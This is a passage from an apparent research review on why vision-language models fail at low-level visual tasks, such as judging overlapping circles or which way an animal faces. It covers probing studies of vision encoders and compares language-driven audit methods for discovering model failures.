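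The results for crossing lines were less clear. In one comparison, accuracy dropped by 24% when a probe trained on lines close together was tested on lines far apart, and by 39% in the reverse case. The probes therefore seem to have relied partly on cues that change with the distance between the lines, and the encoders may not represent a general count of crossings.

A comparison between models also suggests that the language model contributes to the failures. LLaVA-OneVision comes in several sizes that use the same type of vision encoder with different language models. The 0.5-billion-parameter version averaged 18.8% on BlindTest, and the 72-billion-parameter version averaged 45.9%. Differences between the encoders may explain part of this gap, because LLaVA-OneVision's training also adjusts the encoder's weights.

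### Nearly identical embeddings that can still be separated

The CLIP-blind argument treats a cosine similarity above 0.95 as a sign that CLIP has lost the difference between two images. That does not follow, as a slightly larger example shows. Suppose an encoder describes photographs of dogs with three numbers. The first is 7 for every dog, the second varies between −1 and 1 with the background, and the third is 1 if the dog faces left and −1 if it faces right. Two photographs that differ only in the dog's direction might have the embeddings (7, 0, 1) and (7, 0, −1). Their cosine similarity is

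$$\frac{7 \times 7 + 0 \times 0 + 1 \times (-1)}{\sqrt{50} \times \sqrt{50}} = \frac{48}{50} = 0.96$$

A probe that looks only at the third number would still be right about every dog. The similarity is high because the shared 7 outweighs the other numbers. Real CLIP embeddings have a similar shared part. According to *Reevaluating the Intra-Modal Misalignment Hypothesis in CLIP* (2026), image embeddings cluster in one region and text embeddings in another, so the distances between image embeddings are naturally small.

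The difference can also be lost at the same similarity. If changes in the background moved the third number up or down by 3, its sign would be a poor indicator of the dog's direction. Whether the difference can be recovered depends on its size relative to other variation along the same embedding direction, and the similarity of a single pair does not measure this.

Li, Koh and Du (2024), in *On Erroneous Agreements of CLIP Image Embeddings*, tested the point on What'sUp, a set of 820 real photographs by Kamath and colleagues in which one household object is, for example, to the left or right of another. They compared CLIP with LLaVA-1.5 7B, which uses a frozen copy of the same CLIP encoder. The table gives each model's pair accuracy, where chance is again 25%.

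| Difference between the two images | Average CLIP similarity | CLIP | LLaVA-1.5 7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Left or right (first set) | 0.995 | 1.9% | 98.1% |
| On or under | 0.971 | 23.3% | 60.2% |
| Left or right (second set) | 0.955 | 10.8% | 100% |
| In front or behind | 0.902 | 7.8% | 97.1% |

LLaVA-1.5 almost never confused left and right, even though the images in the first set have an average similarity of 0.995. The encoder had therefore recorded where the objects were. CLIP failed because it chooses a caption by cosine similarity alone, and the same caption usually scored higher for both images.

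One weakness of the comparison as a reply to *Eyes Wide Shut?* is that it measures similarity between whole-image embeddings, while LLaVA-1.5 uses patch vectors, which may encode the objects' positions more clearly. If so, LLaVA-1.5's success does not prove that the whole-image embedding encodes those positions. Whole-image similarity would still be a poor guide to what a VLM can detect.

Li, Koh and Du then tried to find out why CLIP does so much worse. They trained it further on LLaVA-1.5's own data, which contains about 13,000 examples with phrases such as "on the left". They also added wrong captions with left and right swapped, and replaced CLIP's text encoder with one made from a large language model. With the image encoder frozen, none of these changes raised accuracy on the first left–right set above 3% of pairs. They did not train CLIP from scratch, so better data from the start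 might still help.

Another of their experiments suggests that having the question makes the difference. They trained LLaVA-1.5 to produce a single embedding, which they compared with captions by cosine similarity, as CLIP does. With the question included in the prompt, the converted model got 30.0% of MMVP's pairs right. Without the question it got 9.3%, which is below CLIP's 14.0%. A single vector computed without the question has to summarise the whole image, so small details get lost. A language model that has both the patch vectors and the question can pick out the relevant details.

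### How much MMVP's pairs leave unused

The success on What'sUp did not carry over to MMVP. Li, Koh and Du corrected some wrongly labelled images and found that LLaVA-1.5 7B got 25.3% of the pairs right, no better than chance. They ran two tests to see whether the model was failing to use information it had.

The first changed only how the model chooses its words. Suppose a model would answer "left" 80% of the time if it saw no image, and 55% of the time when it sees a dog facing right. The image has pushed the model towards "right", but "left" still wins. A method called M3ID strengthens that push. At each word-piece, it compares the model's scores with the image, $l_c$, and without it, $l_u$. If the model gives no option a probability of at least 60%, M3ID uses the adjusted score

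$$l_c + (e^{\lambda t} - 1)(l_c - l_u)$$

where $t$ counts the word-pieces and $\lambda$ is 0.15, so the correction grows as the answer gets longer. In the example, a correction with a weight of 0.2 would be enough to change the answer to "right".

M3ID raised LLaVA-1.5 7B's score from 25.3% to 31.3%. The larger LLaVA-1.5 13B had reached the same score when *Eyes Wide Shut?* added DINOv2's features to CLIP's. So M3ID, which leaves the encoder unchanged, helped as much as adding a second encoder, but both gains are small. With M3ID, the 7B model gave eight more correct answers out of 300 and completed nine more pairs, and its score is still close to chance.

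The second test is more informative. Suppose a model gives "left" a probability of 60% for the left-facing dog and 55% for the right-facing one. It answers "left" both times and fails the pair, but it has registered some of the difference. Li, Koh and Du counted such pairs as passes in the second test, which raises the score expected from guessing to 50%. LLaVA-1.5 7B passed 73.3% of pairs. If it registered the difference on some pairs and guessed on the rest, it registered the difference on about 47%, because 47 plus half of the remaining 53 is about 73. CLIP's whole-image embedding passed 64.0%, which gives 28% by the same calculation.

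On nearly half of MMVP's pairs, then, some trace of the right answer reached the model's output but was too weak to determine the model's choice. The output showed no trace of it on the rest, where the encoder may have lost the detail or the language model may have ignored it completely.

### Following the signal through the language model

Several groups have since found the same gap on other tasks. Fu, Bonnen and colleagues (2025), in *Hidden in plain sight*, compared VLMs with their own vision encoders on six tasks, one of which is to pick which of four points in a second image corresponds to a point marked in the first. The VLMs often did no better than chance, although the encoders' features held the answers. The visual information remained about as accurate at every layer of the VLM, so a loss of information there does not explain the gap. Tuning the prompt helped only a little. Fu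 and colleagues concluded that the bottleneck is the language model's ability to interpret the visual features. *Visual Representations inside the Language Model* (2025) found that the language model refines some of the visual information it receives, while other visual information inside it makes perception worse.

In *Sophon*, Gazak, Swindle and Fletcher (2026) traced the signal almost to the answer. Each image shows a set of blue dots and a red copy that a program has shifted, resized or rotated. A typical question is which way the red dots should move to line up with the blue ones. Four open VLMs with 7 or 8 billion parameters scored between 47% and 52%, about the same as guessing. Claude Opus 4.6, GPT-5.4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro scored between 77% and 83%, and people scored between 84% and 94% on all but one kind of question.

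Linear probes on five vision encoders, including CLIP and DINOv2, identified the direction 83% to 85% of the time. In the open models, probes on the language model's last layer, just before the answer, distinguished left from right 80% to 86% of the time. The models could also follow the task instructions. When LLaVA-NeXT received the dots' positions as text, its accuracy at naming the direction rose from 41% to 85% on the simplest version, in which the dots lie along a line.

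The models could learn to use this signal with further training. After 1,000 examples, the four models' accuracy rose by 25 to 35 points, while the accuracy of probes on their encoders changed by less than one point. Gazak and colleagues then undid parts of the training to see which mattered. Removing every change on the vision side altered the models' accuracy by at most 1.3 points, while removing the changes to the early and middle layers of the language model brought all four back to between 52% and 55%. This is stronger evidence than a probe can give, because the VLM itself produces the right answers from almost the same visual features.

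The encoder probes reached 97% to 100% on shifts and changes of size but only 57% to 78% on rotation. Training Qwen2.5-VL on 1,000 examples of rotation alone left it at 51%, which is chance.

### What a probe can miss or overstate

The main objection to probes is that they train on thousands of labelled examples of a single task, while the VLM has had no such training. The probe trained on 8,880 drawings to recognise overlapping circles may have learned to pick up a faint pattern that nothing in the VLM responds to. In that case the information is present, but saying that the language model "fails to decode" it misleadingly implies that it was easy to use. A useful control would be to train the same probe on an encoder with random weights. If that probe also scored 99%, the result would reflect the simplicity of the drawings more than what the encoder has learned.

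Probe results need cautious interpretation because the signal a probe finds can have almost no direct effect on the model's answer. In *Sophon*'s models, the direction along which a probe could best separate "left" from "right" was 81° to 88° away from the direction that raises the score of the word "left" over "right". Two random directions in spaces this large are about 90° apart. The angle stayed close to 90° even in models that had learned to choose correctly between the two words more than 90% of the time. These models evidently turn the signal into an answer indirectly, and a probe can't show how.

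The choice of readout also changes the conclusion about what the encoder has recorded. On What'sUp, CLIP's own matching score fails to distinguish left from right, but LLaVA-1.5 uses the same encoder and distinguishes them almost perfectly. *Response Wide Shut?* (Chandhok, Fan and colleagues, 2025) compared VLMs' answers with probes of the encoder, the adapter and the language model's output. According to Li, Koh and Du, an earlier version of that work attributed errors about spatial relations to the encoder because CLIP scored so low on them. The What'sUp results show why a low CLIP score is weak evidence that the encoder causes these errors.

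A failed probe does not prove that information is missing. The information may be present in a form that a weighted sum can't extract, or averaging the patch vectors may have obscured it. In *LLMs Can Compensate for Deficiencies in Visual Representations*, Takishita, Gala and colleagues (2025) disabled some of the exchange of information between patches in three VLMs with CLIP encoders. The language models largely made up for the loss, so a language model can sometimes do processing that the encoder has not done.

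*Encoded but Unused* (Veikherman, Ventura and colleagues, 2026) estimates that, on questions about an object's colour, material or shape, the encoder had recorded the necessary evidence in 84.4% of LLaVA's errors and 70.0% of Qwen's. These estimates allow for errors by the probe, and their cautious lower limits are 77.5% and 61.0%. Even at those limits, most of the errors come from unused information. But captions tend to mention colours and materials, so the share could well be lower for a property such as the direction an animal faces.

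### Missing, unused or undecided

The evidence that visual information goes unused is strongest for shifted and resized dots, where models learned to answer correctly while their visual features hardly changed. It is also strong for left and right on What'sUp, where the answer depends on which language model receives the features. LLaVA-1.5 got 97.1% of pairs right when asked whether one object was in front of or behind another, but LLaMA-3-V and Phi-3-V, which also have frozen encoders, got 41.2% and 13.7%. Information about overlapping circles and the slant of dotted surfaces probably goes unused too, since probes recover both accurately from features that the language model receives. The same seems to hold for shapes without names, on which *VLMs Need Words* (2026) found that probes succeed where VLMs do badly. The evidence is weaker for crossing lines because of the poor transfer between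 distances.

No low-level failure is an equally clear case of missing information. Rotation comes closest, because five encoders recorded it poorly and training on 1,000 examples did not help, though that may have been too few. The MMVP pairs on which LLaVA-1.5 showed no trace of the right answer may also be cases of missing information. Adding DINOv2 improved performance, which suggests that CLIP had lost information in at least a few of them.

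For many of the best-known failures, it is still unknown whether the vision encoder records the information needed. Rahmanzadehgervi and colleagues probed only two of BlindTest's seven tasks, and their probes did not cover counting interlaced shapes, reading grids or following paths. It is also unknown whether the encoder records which way a dog or a bus faces, the property that GPT-4V most often got wrong, because What'sUp tests where objects are and not which way they point. A linear probe on LLaVA-1.5's patch vectors, trained on photographs of animals and tested on kinds of animal it had not seen, could test this with little effort. Only the developers of the leading closed models can run such a test on them, since a probe needs access to the model's internal features.

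## What audits that start from words have found

A linear probe can only test for a failure that someone already suspects. To find unsuspected failures, researchers have built search tools, most of which rely on a person or a language model to describe possible weaknesses in words. These tools have found many real failures, but few resemble the errors about dogs and circles in MMVP and BlindTest. Some of the tools can't fairly be said to have missed such errors, because the systems they examined can't answer questions about a picture.

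### Audits from before chat VLMs

In AdaVision (Gao and colleagues, December 2022), the user types a topic such as "stop sign". CLIP retrieves matching pictures from LAION-5B, a set of five billion web images, and the user marks some of the audited model's outputs as right, wrong or off-topic. The next search combines the embeddings of the typed words and of up to three of the pictures, preferably ones the model got wrong. The search can therefore move towards pictures that share a feature the user has no word for, if CLIP's embeddings reflect that feature. When a topic stops yielding errors, GPT-3 suggests others, for example by listing conditions that would make a stop sign hard to see.

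Forty people tried the tool: sixteen on an image classifier, sixteen on Google's object detector and eight on a captioning model. They found that the classifier associated kitchen countertops with microwaves and witch hats with cauldrons, and that the detector missed stop signs and bicycles partly covered by snow. The captioning model made mistakes about oven mitts and about musical instruments held near the mouth. Users found almost twice as many errors with the tool as with a version that searched only by the topic's words.

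The study's rules counted few low-level errors as failures. The classifier passed if it named any object in the picture, and the detector failed only if it reported none of the stop signs or bicycles. People testing the captioning model had to count only mistakes about objects and actions that would badly mislead a visually impaired person, so a caption that had a dog facing the wrong way would have passed.

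A few months earlier, in August 2022, *Discovering Bugs in Vision Models using Off-the-shelf Image Generation and Captioning* (Wiles, Albuquerque and Gowal) had automated more of the process. It tested an image classifier trained on ImageNet. An image generator draws many pictures of one class, such as flies, and a captioning model describes the ones the classifier gets wrong. Each description becomes a hypothesis about the cause. The generator then draws new pictures to fit the description, and a higher error rate on those pictures supports the hypothesis. Apart from the class name, the method uses words only after the classifier has made errors.

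The classifier mislabelled 0.48% of the generated flies, but 4.11% of flies on a flower. It called a fly a bee about 500 times as often when there was a flower (0.72% against 0.0014%). It labelled 0.00047% of crayfish "chainlink fence", but 1.73% of crayfish in a net. Wiles and colleagues kept generating pictures until 20 had the wrong label they were looking for, so the 0.00047% rate implies more than four million pictures. Most of the pictures that fit the descriptions still got the right label.

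The captions could mention how the animal was positioned relative to the camera, so this method could have shown that an unusual pose makes a classifier confuse two species. But it had no way to test whether the classifier gets the pose itself wrong, because the classifier outputs only a class name.

### Sentence pairs that CLIP confuses

Tong, Jones and Steinhardt (2023), in *Mass-Producing Failures of Multimodal Systems with Language Models*, audited CLIP's text encoder, which many image generators use to process prompts. If the encoder gives "a table with a few cups" and "a table with many cups" nearly the same embedding, a generator will tend to draw the same picture for both, and at least one will be wrong. Tong and colleagues call this "erroneous agreement".

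Their system, MultiMon, works in three steps:

1. A program compares every pair of sentences in a large collection and looks for pairs that CLIP embeds similarly but a second text encoder, DistilRoBERTa, does not (a similarity below 0.7). DistilRoBERTa has the role that DINOv2 later had in the search for image pairs. The captions of the COCO photographs alone yielded 2.1 million pairs.
2. GPT-4 receives the 150 pairs with the highest CLIP similarity and lists the general types of failure it sees in them.
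3. For each type, GPT-4 writes 82 new pairs. A new pair counts as a success if its CLIP similarity is above 0.88, a level at which about 65% of pairs led to a wrong picture when people checked.

MultiMon works entirely on sentences, but it doesn't require anyone to guess a weakness before the search begins, so it is only partly an audit that starts from words.

Given the same two collections of sentences, GPT-4 named 14 systematic failures, Claude v1.3 named 11, and GPT-3.5 named 8. The table gives the success rate of each of GPT-4's categories and the closest match, if any, among the nine patterns that GPT-4 later named from MMVP's questions. The matching involves some judgement.

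| MultiMon category | Success rate | Closest pattern from image pairs |
|---|---|---|
| Negation | 100% | Presence of specific features |
| Quantifiers ("few", "many") | 98.7% | Quantity and count |
| Past, present or future | 96.2% | |
| Who does what to whom | 91.5% | |
| Absence or presence of an object | 91.5% | Presence of specific features |
| Spatial relations | 89.6% | Positional and relational context |
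| Subtle differences in meaning | 86.6% | |
| Numbers | 72.0% | Quantity and count |
| Near synonyms | 65.9% | |
| Intensity of an action | 62.5% | |
| Identity of the subject (sex, age) | 62.2% | |
| Actions and states | 41.5% | State and condition |
| Attributes such as colour and size | 35.3% | Colour and appearance |
| Homonyms | 1.2% | |

Seven of the 14 categories correspond to five of the nine patterns. The two studies also agree on colour, which was relatively easy for CLIP's text encoder and was the pattern its image encoder handled best. Some of the overlap may come from the method, because the studies share a lead author and both used GPT-4 to name the categories.

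The four patterns with no clear counterpart in MultiMon's list are orientation, viewpoint, text in the picture and physical structure. GPT-4's description of "spatial relations" mentions orientation, but only as something an image generator might get wrong as a result of that failure. Orientation and text are among the patterns on which CLIP-type encoders did worst.

Not every category on the list is a genuine weakness. CLIP confused only one of the 82 homonym pairs, although homonyms seem like an obvious problem for a text encoder. In the "near synonyms" category, a high similarity may be correct because the two sentences mean almost the same thing.

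### What GPT-4 named without the pairs

Tong and colleagues tested whether the search for sentence pairs was necessary, since GPT-4's training data might already have described CLIP's weaknesses. They gave GPT-4 the same request without any pairs, and it named only two of the 14 failures, homonyms and subtle differences. The new pairs it wrote for them succeeded 4.9% and 53.7% of the time, an average of 29.3%. With the mined pairs, the 14 categories averaged 71%.

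Those two averages cover different categories, so comparing them exaggerates how much the pairs improved GPT-4's descriptions. On homonyms and subtle differences alone, the average with the pairs was 43.9%, and homonyms failed with or without them. The pairs helped mainly by leading GPT-4 to name 12 other categories that it did not name without them, including negation, number and spatial relations, all of which have everyday words.

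This is the most direct evidence that a language model asked to guess a system's weaknesses will overlook many that it could easily describe. The evidence is limited, though, because it comes from one model in 2023 and one prompt, which the researchers had written for use with examples and then shortened. A request for fifty possible weaknesses might have produced negation and number, and a model from 2026 might do better still. The test also did not include people, who had already thought of several items on the list. Other researchers had shown with benchmarks that CLIP largely ignores word order, and with user studies that image generators get spatial relations wrong.

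A second comparison, based on human judgement, supports mining more strongly. Tong and colleagues ran the last two steps of MultiMon on random pairs of captions instead of confused ones, so GPT-4 still had examples to work from. Image generators then drew 100 of the resulting sentence pairs and 100 of MultiMon's, and two of the researchers judged the pictures without knowing which method had produced each pair. They found at least one wrong picture for 80% of MultiMon's pairs and 20.5% of the others.

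All of this concerns text-to-image systems. MultiMon could not test whether a VLM can tell where a line ends, and its caption collections contain only differences that someone had written down.

### Objects and scenes that mislead VLMs

Later audits examined models that take pictures and answer in text. *SpurLens* (Hosseini, Nawathe and colleagues, 2025) tests how far VLMs rely on an object's surroundings to recognise it. For each object, GPT-4 suggests 32 things that often appear with it, such as a road for a fire hydrant. An object detector ranks photographs by how clearly each suggested thing appears in them. The VLM then says whether the object itself is present in the 50 or 100 photographs at each end of the ranking, and the tool reports the suggestion that makes the biggest difference to the VLM's answers.

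GPT-4o-mini recognised objects in 88.0% of COCO photographs that contained the accompanying thing and in 67.6% of those without it. For Qwen3.5 9B, a 2026 model, the figures were 96.9% and 86.4%. The surroundings also led models to report absent objects. Qwen3.5 did this in 6.8% of photographs with the accompanying thing and 0.3% of those without it. Picking the largest of up to 32 differences exaggerates the typical effect, but Hosseini and colleagues compared their results with a random baseline and found that chance does not explain them.

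Words limit this search at two points. GPT-4 has to suggest the accompanying thing, and the detector has to be able to find it by name, so a filter removes suggestions such as "sunlight". SpurLens always asks the VLM whether a named object is present, so it can find errors that belong under "presence of specific features", but none about count, direction or contact.

*Blind Spot Navigation* (Pan, Tong and colleagues, 2025) searches more widely. Language models write about 1,150 captions on people, animals, objects and places, and an image generator draws them. A VLM describes each picture or answers questions about it, and a program scores how well its response matches the original caption. Over six rounds, GPT-4o combines and alters the captions, and the search keeps those with the lowest scores. By the end, the average score of seven VLMs had fallen by about 73%.

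The most common words in the final captions were "palace", "skyscraper" and "cyberpunk" for LLaVA-1.5; "underwater", "jellyfish" and "mermaid" for Qwen2-VL; and "wizard", "castle" and "fantasy" for Llama 3.2. These words name subjects and styles and don't show what the model got wrong. A model that scores badly on a picture of a jellyfish may have miscounted the tentacles, or may have described the picture accurately but in different words from the caption.

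That second possibility is hard to dismiss because the scoring treats the caption as the truth. If the generator leaves out something the caption mentions, a VLM that describes the picture correctly loses points. People rated the match between captions and pictures at 4.0 out of 5 in the first, third and fifth rounds, so less faithful pictures don't explain the fall in scores. But an elaborate caption could still lower the score of a brief, accurate description. It is unclear how much of the 73% reflects visual errors.

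### Language models that write the questions

An auditor that writes its own questions about ordinary photographs can cover anything it can put into words, including direction and number. *ConMe* (Huang, Lin and colleagues, 2024) uses GPT-4V as the auditor. GPT-4V describes a COCO photograph and is given four weaker VLMs' descriptions of it. It then writes ten questions about details the four models seem to have missed, each with a right answer and wrong ones. After it is given the models' answers, it writes harder questions. Removing every question that all four models answered correctly left 24,347 questions on 919 photographs.

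Accuracy was up to 33 points lower than on an earlier benchmark, but the filter caused much of that drop. LLaVA-1.6 7B scored 89.2% on the earlier benchmark, about 80% on the second-round questions before filtering, and 57.5% after filtering. Two open models that weren't used to write or filter the questions dropped 12 and 15 points, which is a better guide to how much harder the questions are. A manual check found mistakes in about 20% of the questions, though the models scored almost the same on 1,000 verified questions as on the full set.

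Some of the errors in ConMe were low-level. LLaVA-1.6 got 53% of the counting questions wrong, no better than guessing between two options, and GPT-4V did worst at judging how near things were to each other. However, people had written the list of error categories in advance and a language model only sorted the mistakes into it, so ConMe confirmed that counting and nearness were weak points but did not discover these categories.

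More recently, Liu, Mao and colleagues (2025), in *Differences That Matter*, trained a 4-billion-parameter VLM called AuditDM to write questions, captions for new images and instructions for editing existing ones. Training rewarded outputs that made the audited model's answer differ from that of a group of other models. Like the use of disagreement between CLIP and DINOv2, this method misses errors that all the models share. AuditDM exposed an error in 91.1% of 20,000 attempts, compared with 21.4% without training.

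AuditDM found more than 20 types of failure in PaliGemma 2, an open Google model, including mistakes in reading clocks and comparing sizes. It also found that the 28-billion-parameter version was worse than the 3-billion one at counting and recognising colours. So an audit conducted in language can find low-level failures when the auditor is rewarded for finding errors and given photographs.

*VisionPsy-Nano* (2026) describes a related loop in which a stronger VLM tests a small one and catalogues its weaknesses. The developers started the catalogue with their own hypotheses. Over several rounds, the loop rewrote all of them and added categories that none had covered, such as refusals and gibberish arithmetic. But the additions that the developers mention concern the small model's behavior more than its visual perception.

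### A questioner that learns from its successes

Jain, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Discovering Failure Modes in Vision–Language Models using RL*, compared several such methods on the same 1,000 COCO photographs. Their questioner, the small open model Qwen2.5-VL 3B, learns by reinforcement learning (training by reward) to ask questions that another VLM gets wrong. A larger model checks whether each question is clear and answerable from the photograph, and whether the answer is right. The reward for a question is

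$$R = \lambda_1\,(\delta_{\text{new}} + \delta_{\text{opening}})\,V\,(1 - C) - \lambda_2\,(1 - V)$$

where $V$ is 1 for a valid question and 0 otherwise, $C$ is 1 if the answer is correct, and $\lambda_1$ and $\lambda_2$ are fixed weights. A question therefore earns a positive reward only if it is valid and the VLM gets it wrong. An invalid question costs $\lambda_2$.

The two $\delta$ terms reward variety. $\delta_{\text{new}}$ is 1 minus the question's highest cosine similarity to any earlier question that the VLM got wrong on the same photograph. $\delta_{\text{opening}}$ is $1/(1+n)$, where $n$ is the number of earlier recorded questions with the same first two words. If 99 recorded questions begin with "How many", the next one that does gets 1/100 for its opening. If its highest similarity is 0.7, its total for variety is 0.3 + 0.01 = 0.31. A question with a new opening and a highest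 similarity of 0.4 gets 0.6 + 1 = 1.6.

In the following results, Qwen2.5-VL 3B both generates and answers the questions. The last column counts the distinct skills the questions require, as labelled by a language model.

| How the questioner works | Valid questions | Wrong answers to valid questions | Skills |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompting alone, no training | 83.73% | 32.20% | 109 |
| Training on existing failure benchmarks | 83.86% | 37.02% | 99 |
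| Repeated training on its own successful questions | 88.37% | 38.36% | 103 |
| ConMe's two-round prompting | 76.63% | 39.89% | 107 |
| Reinforcement learning | 83.44% | 47.58% | 126 |
| Existing benchmarks, then reinforcement learning | 86.70% | 50.73% | 109 |
| Reinforcement learning without the variety terms | 89.67% | 66.70% | 108 |

A separate model, Gemini 3 Flash, did the final marking. It disagreed with people on 25% of answers, which is a lot compared with the trained questioner's eight-point lead over ConMe's method. If marking errors affected every method equally, they would make the lead look smaller than it is. But the trained questioner writes longer and more roundabout questions, and the marker may make more mistakes on those. Jain and colleagues report that human judgements confirmed the gain.

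The last row of the table has the highest error rate but also the least varied question openings. Without the variety terms, the questioner kept returning to a few types of question that produced errors, such as those that begin with "How many". This repetition is bad for an audit meant to discover new failures, but it shows that a search run entirely through language found a low-level weakness, counting, without anyone pointing it out. The questioner exploited that weakness so heavily that the researchers had to penalise repetition. Even with the variety terms, it concentrated on estimating quantities early in training and moved on to other questions later.

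Reinforcement learning also led to 11 skills that none of the other methods covered. Several sound similar to the tasks in BlindTest, including "connector connectivity" (wrong answers to 54.6% of questions), "attachment detection" (52.3%) and "adjacency relations" (51.4%). The count excludes skills with 20 or fewer questions, so the other methods may have produced a few questions about these 11.

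"Continuity detection" was another of the 11, but only the questioner first trained on existing benchmarks found it. One of those benchmarks was MMVP, so that questioner had already seen human-written questions about CLIP-blind pairs. Its success therefore doesn't clearly show that a search through language can find such a failure unaided. "Connector connectivity" is better evidence because the questioner without that training also found it.

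The error rates for single skills also call for caution because the trained questioner's questions required 3.3 skills on average. One question was which traffic light was immediately to the left of a train and south-west of a stop sign. A wrong answer to such a question counts against every skill involved, whether the model failed to find the stop sign, confused left and right or misparsed the sentence. BlindTest avoids this problem by changing one detail of its drawings at a time.

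Results with larger models help separate temporary weaknesses from stubborn ones. Wrong answers on "adjacency relations" fell from 51.4% for Qwen2.5-VL 3B to 16.4% for Qwen3-VL 8B. On "connector connectivity" they fell only from 54.6% to 41.3%, and the 8B model still got 52.8% wrong when the questions came from a 7-billion-parameter model. Jain and colleagues tested no model above 8 billion parameters, so it is not known whether the strongest models of 2026 share this weakness. None of the skills they single out as new or hardest is clearly about which way something faces.

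## Why word-based audits missed these failures

Nobody has yet compared an audit that starts from words with one that doesn't on the same model, images and budget. An explanation of why word-based audits missed the errors about circles and dogs therefore has to draw on experiments about separate parts of an audit. One BlindTest image makes a useful test case. It shows two circles, each 96 pixels wide, with a gap of 4.8 pixels between them. If a VLM answers that they overlap, an audit could lose this error at any of the five points where words enter:

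| Where words enter | How the audit could lose the error | Support for this explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Choosing the weakness | Nobody suggests testing small gaps | Experiments on captions and on one language model; inferred for gaps |
| Obtaining images | An image generator makes the gap too wide or closes it | Experiments on other geometry; inferred for small gaps |
| Writing the question | The auditor asks about something else, such as colour | Experiments on wording; otherwise inferred |
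| Judging the answer | A VLM judge also mistakes the gap for an overlap | Experiments with other images; inferred for circles |
| Naming the pattern | A label such as "spatial reasoning" omits the size of the gap | Stated by the authors of one audit; inferred for circles |

### Weaknesses that nobody proposes

Captions rarely mention spatial relations or counts, and people may overlook the same things when they list what a model could get wrong. To find out whether captions omit these facts because they are hard to express, Kamath and colleagues gave people different instructions for captioning the same 100 photographs. With the standard instructions, 8 captions described a spatial relation and 2 contained a negation, such as a remark that something was absent. When the instructions asked for objects' positions, 21 captions described a spatial relation, and when they asked for negation, 52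 captions contained one. People could evidently express these facts when asked, but asking for one kind of fact did not bring out the others. The two sets of instructions that asked for counts and positions produced at most one caption about what came before or after the moment in the photograph.

Text written by language models shows a similar pattern. The developers of LLaVA asked GPT-4 to include counts and relative positions in the training text it wrote. Counting words appear in 12.4% of LLaVA-1.5's training data, but Kamath and colleagues estimate that only 6.0% of the data includes a count of something visible. Some of the other text was wrong, such as descriptions that placed an object to the left of something when it was on the right.

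An auditor that learned from such text may be slow to suggest that models struggle with contact between shapes. This is an inference, because the study did not cover contact or ask anyone to predict a model's errors. The MultiMon experiment provides more direct evidence, since GPT-4, given no examples, named only 2 of 14 failures.

The number of suspected weaknesses also matters, because a long list will probably include some that a short list leaves out. When Jain and colleagues had their trained questioner write one question per photograph, the questions covered 78 skills. Two questions per photograph covered 126 skills, and four covered 137. Part of this increase is automatic, because a skill counted only if more than 20 questions required it, and more skills pass that threshold when there are more questions.

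### Pictures that are not exact enough

An auditor who thinks of small gaps might ask an image generator for two circles separated by a twentieth of their diameter. If the generator leaves a gap of 20 pixels instead of the requested 5, the VLM may well answer correctly, and the auditor will drop the idea. If the generator makes the circles overlap and the VLM correctly says so, its answer will look like an error.

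*MathGen* (Liu, Shen and colleagues, 2026) measured how accurately image generators draw mathematical figures. Scripts checked each picture for properties such as angles and intersections, and their results matched human judgments 95.4% of the time. The best generator, Google's Nano Banana Pro, solved 72% of the plane geometry problems, which include crossing lines and curves, and 42% of the set problems, which include drawing regions that overlap or stay apart. When 70 problems were recast in everyday scenes, Nano Banana Pro's accuracy fell from 42.9% to 32.9%, and that of OpenAI's GPT-Image-1.5 fell from 38.6% to 18.6%.

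The generators in earlier audits were probably much worse. Wiles and colleagues used Google's Imagen in 2022, and Imagen 4, a later version, scored only 12% on plane geometry and 0% on sets in *MathGen*. Yet they found that their generator drew the wrong object for only 1.45% of unambiguous prompts, so it was good enough for an audit about flies on flowers, but probably not for one about narrow gaps. *MathGen* has no separate score for narrow gaps, so its relevance to the two circles is an inference.

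Image search has a related weakness. AdaVision uses CLIP to find images, so a search for "two circles that almost touch" would depend on an encoder that is poor at matching images with descriptions of spatial relations.

An auditor can avoid both problems by writing a program that draws the picture. *GenOlympiad* (Hu, Bell and Zheng, 2026) compared this approach with using an image generator on deliberately very hard prompts, such as ones that ask for 35 objects or an exact angle. In the quantity and precision category, the image generator Nano Banana Pro met every requirement in 17.1% of its pictures, while GPT-6 Astra, which wrote code to produce its pictures, did so in 40.8%. Two circles with a given gap are far simpler than most of these prompts and take only a few lines of code. The loss of precision therefore comes from choosing an image generator, which an audit that starts from a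 sentence doesn't have to use.

### Questions about something else

Even with an accurate picture, the auditor may ask about the wrong feature, such as the circles' colour, or ask for a description and accept "two circles side by side". The VLM would pass both tests. No study has measured how often this happens, so this part of the explanation is an inference.

Wording affects scores even when the question is about the right feature. Rahmanzadehgervi and colleagues found that Claude 3 Sonnet scored 89.6% on the circle task when the question used "overlapping" and 83.3% when it used "touching", while Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored higher with "touching". An auditor who used only "overlapping" would rank the older model higher, and one who used only "touching" would rank the newer model higher. But both wordings exposed errors in both models, so either would have revealed the weakness.

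### Judges that share the fault

If a VLM wrongly answers that two circles overlap, and a VLM judge makes the same mistake, the judge will mark the answer as correct. BlindTest avoids this problem because a program computes the right answers from the shapes' coordinates.

A judge can also fail when it sees the image correctly. *Mitigating Perceptual Judgment Bias in Multimodal LLM-as-a-Judge* (Park, Choi and colleagues, 2026) gave judges a correct response and a copy with a false visual detail, such as a wrong colour or count. Qwen2.5-VL 7B failed to prefer the correct response 30.5% of the time. In 14.0% of all cases, it also answered wrongly when asked about the detail directly, so it had probably misperceived the image. In another 16.4%, it answered the direct question correctly but still failed to prefer the correct response. For Flex-Judge-VL 7B, a model built for judging, the two figures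 were 9.4% and 14.1%. Some of the correct direct answers may have been guesses, so the second kind of error could be somewhat rarer than these figures.

Khanbayov and Kurban (2026), in *A Low Grounding Score Is Not an Ungrounded Judge*, changed the image instead of the text. They edited each image so that a false statement about it became true, then checked whether the judge changed its verdict. To allow for verdicts that change at random, they subtracted the rate of change after a harmless re-encoding of the image:

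$$\text{score} = P(\text{verdict changes after edit}) - P(\text{verdict changes after re-encoding})$$

A judge scores 0.5 if it changes its verdict after 60% of the edits and 10% of the re-encodings, and 0 if it ignores the image. The average scores of the nine judges ranged from −0.01 for Llama-3.2-Vision to 0.70 for Gemini 3.5 Flash, with GPT-4o at 0.43.

Khanbayov and Kurban warn that a judge may score low because it failed to perceive the edit to an image, not because it ignores images. Llama-3.2-Vision scored 0 on one set of 22 questions, even though it detected every visual error planted in the text when the images were unedited. The distinction matters when choosing a judge but not in the case of the two circles, because a judge that fails to perceive the gap will give the same verdict whether or not the gap is there.

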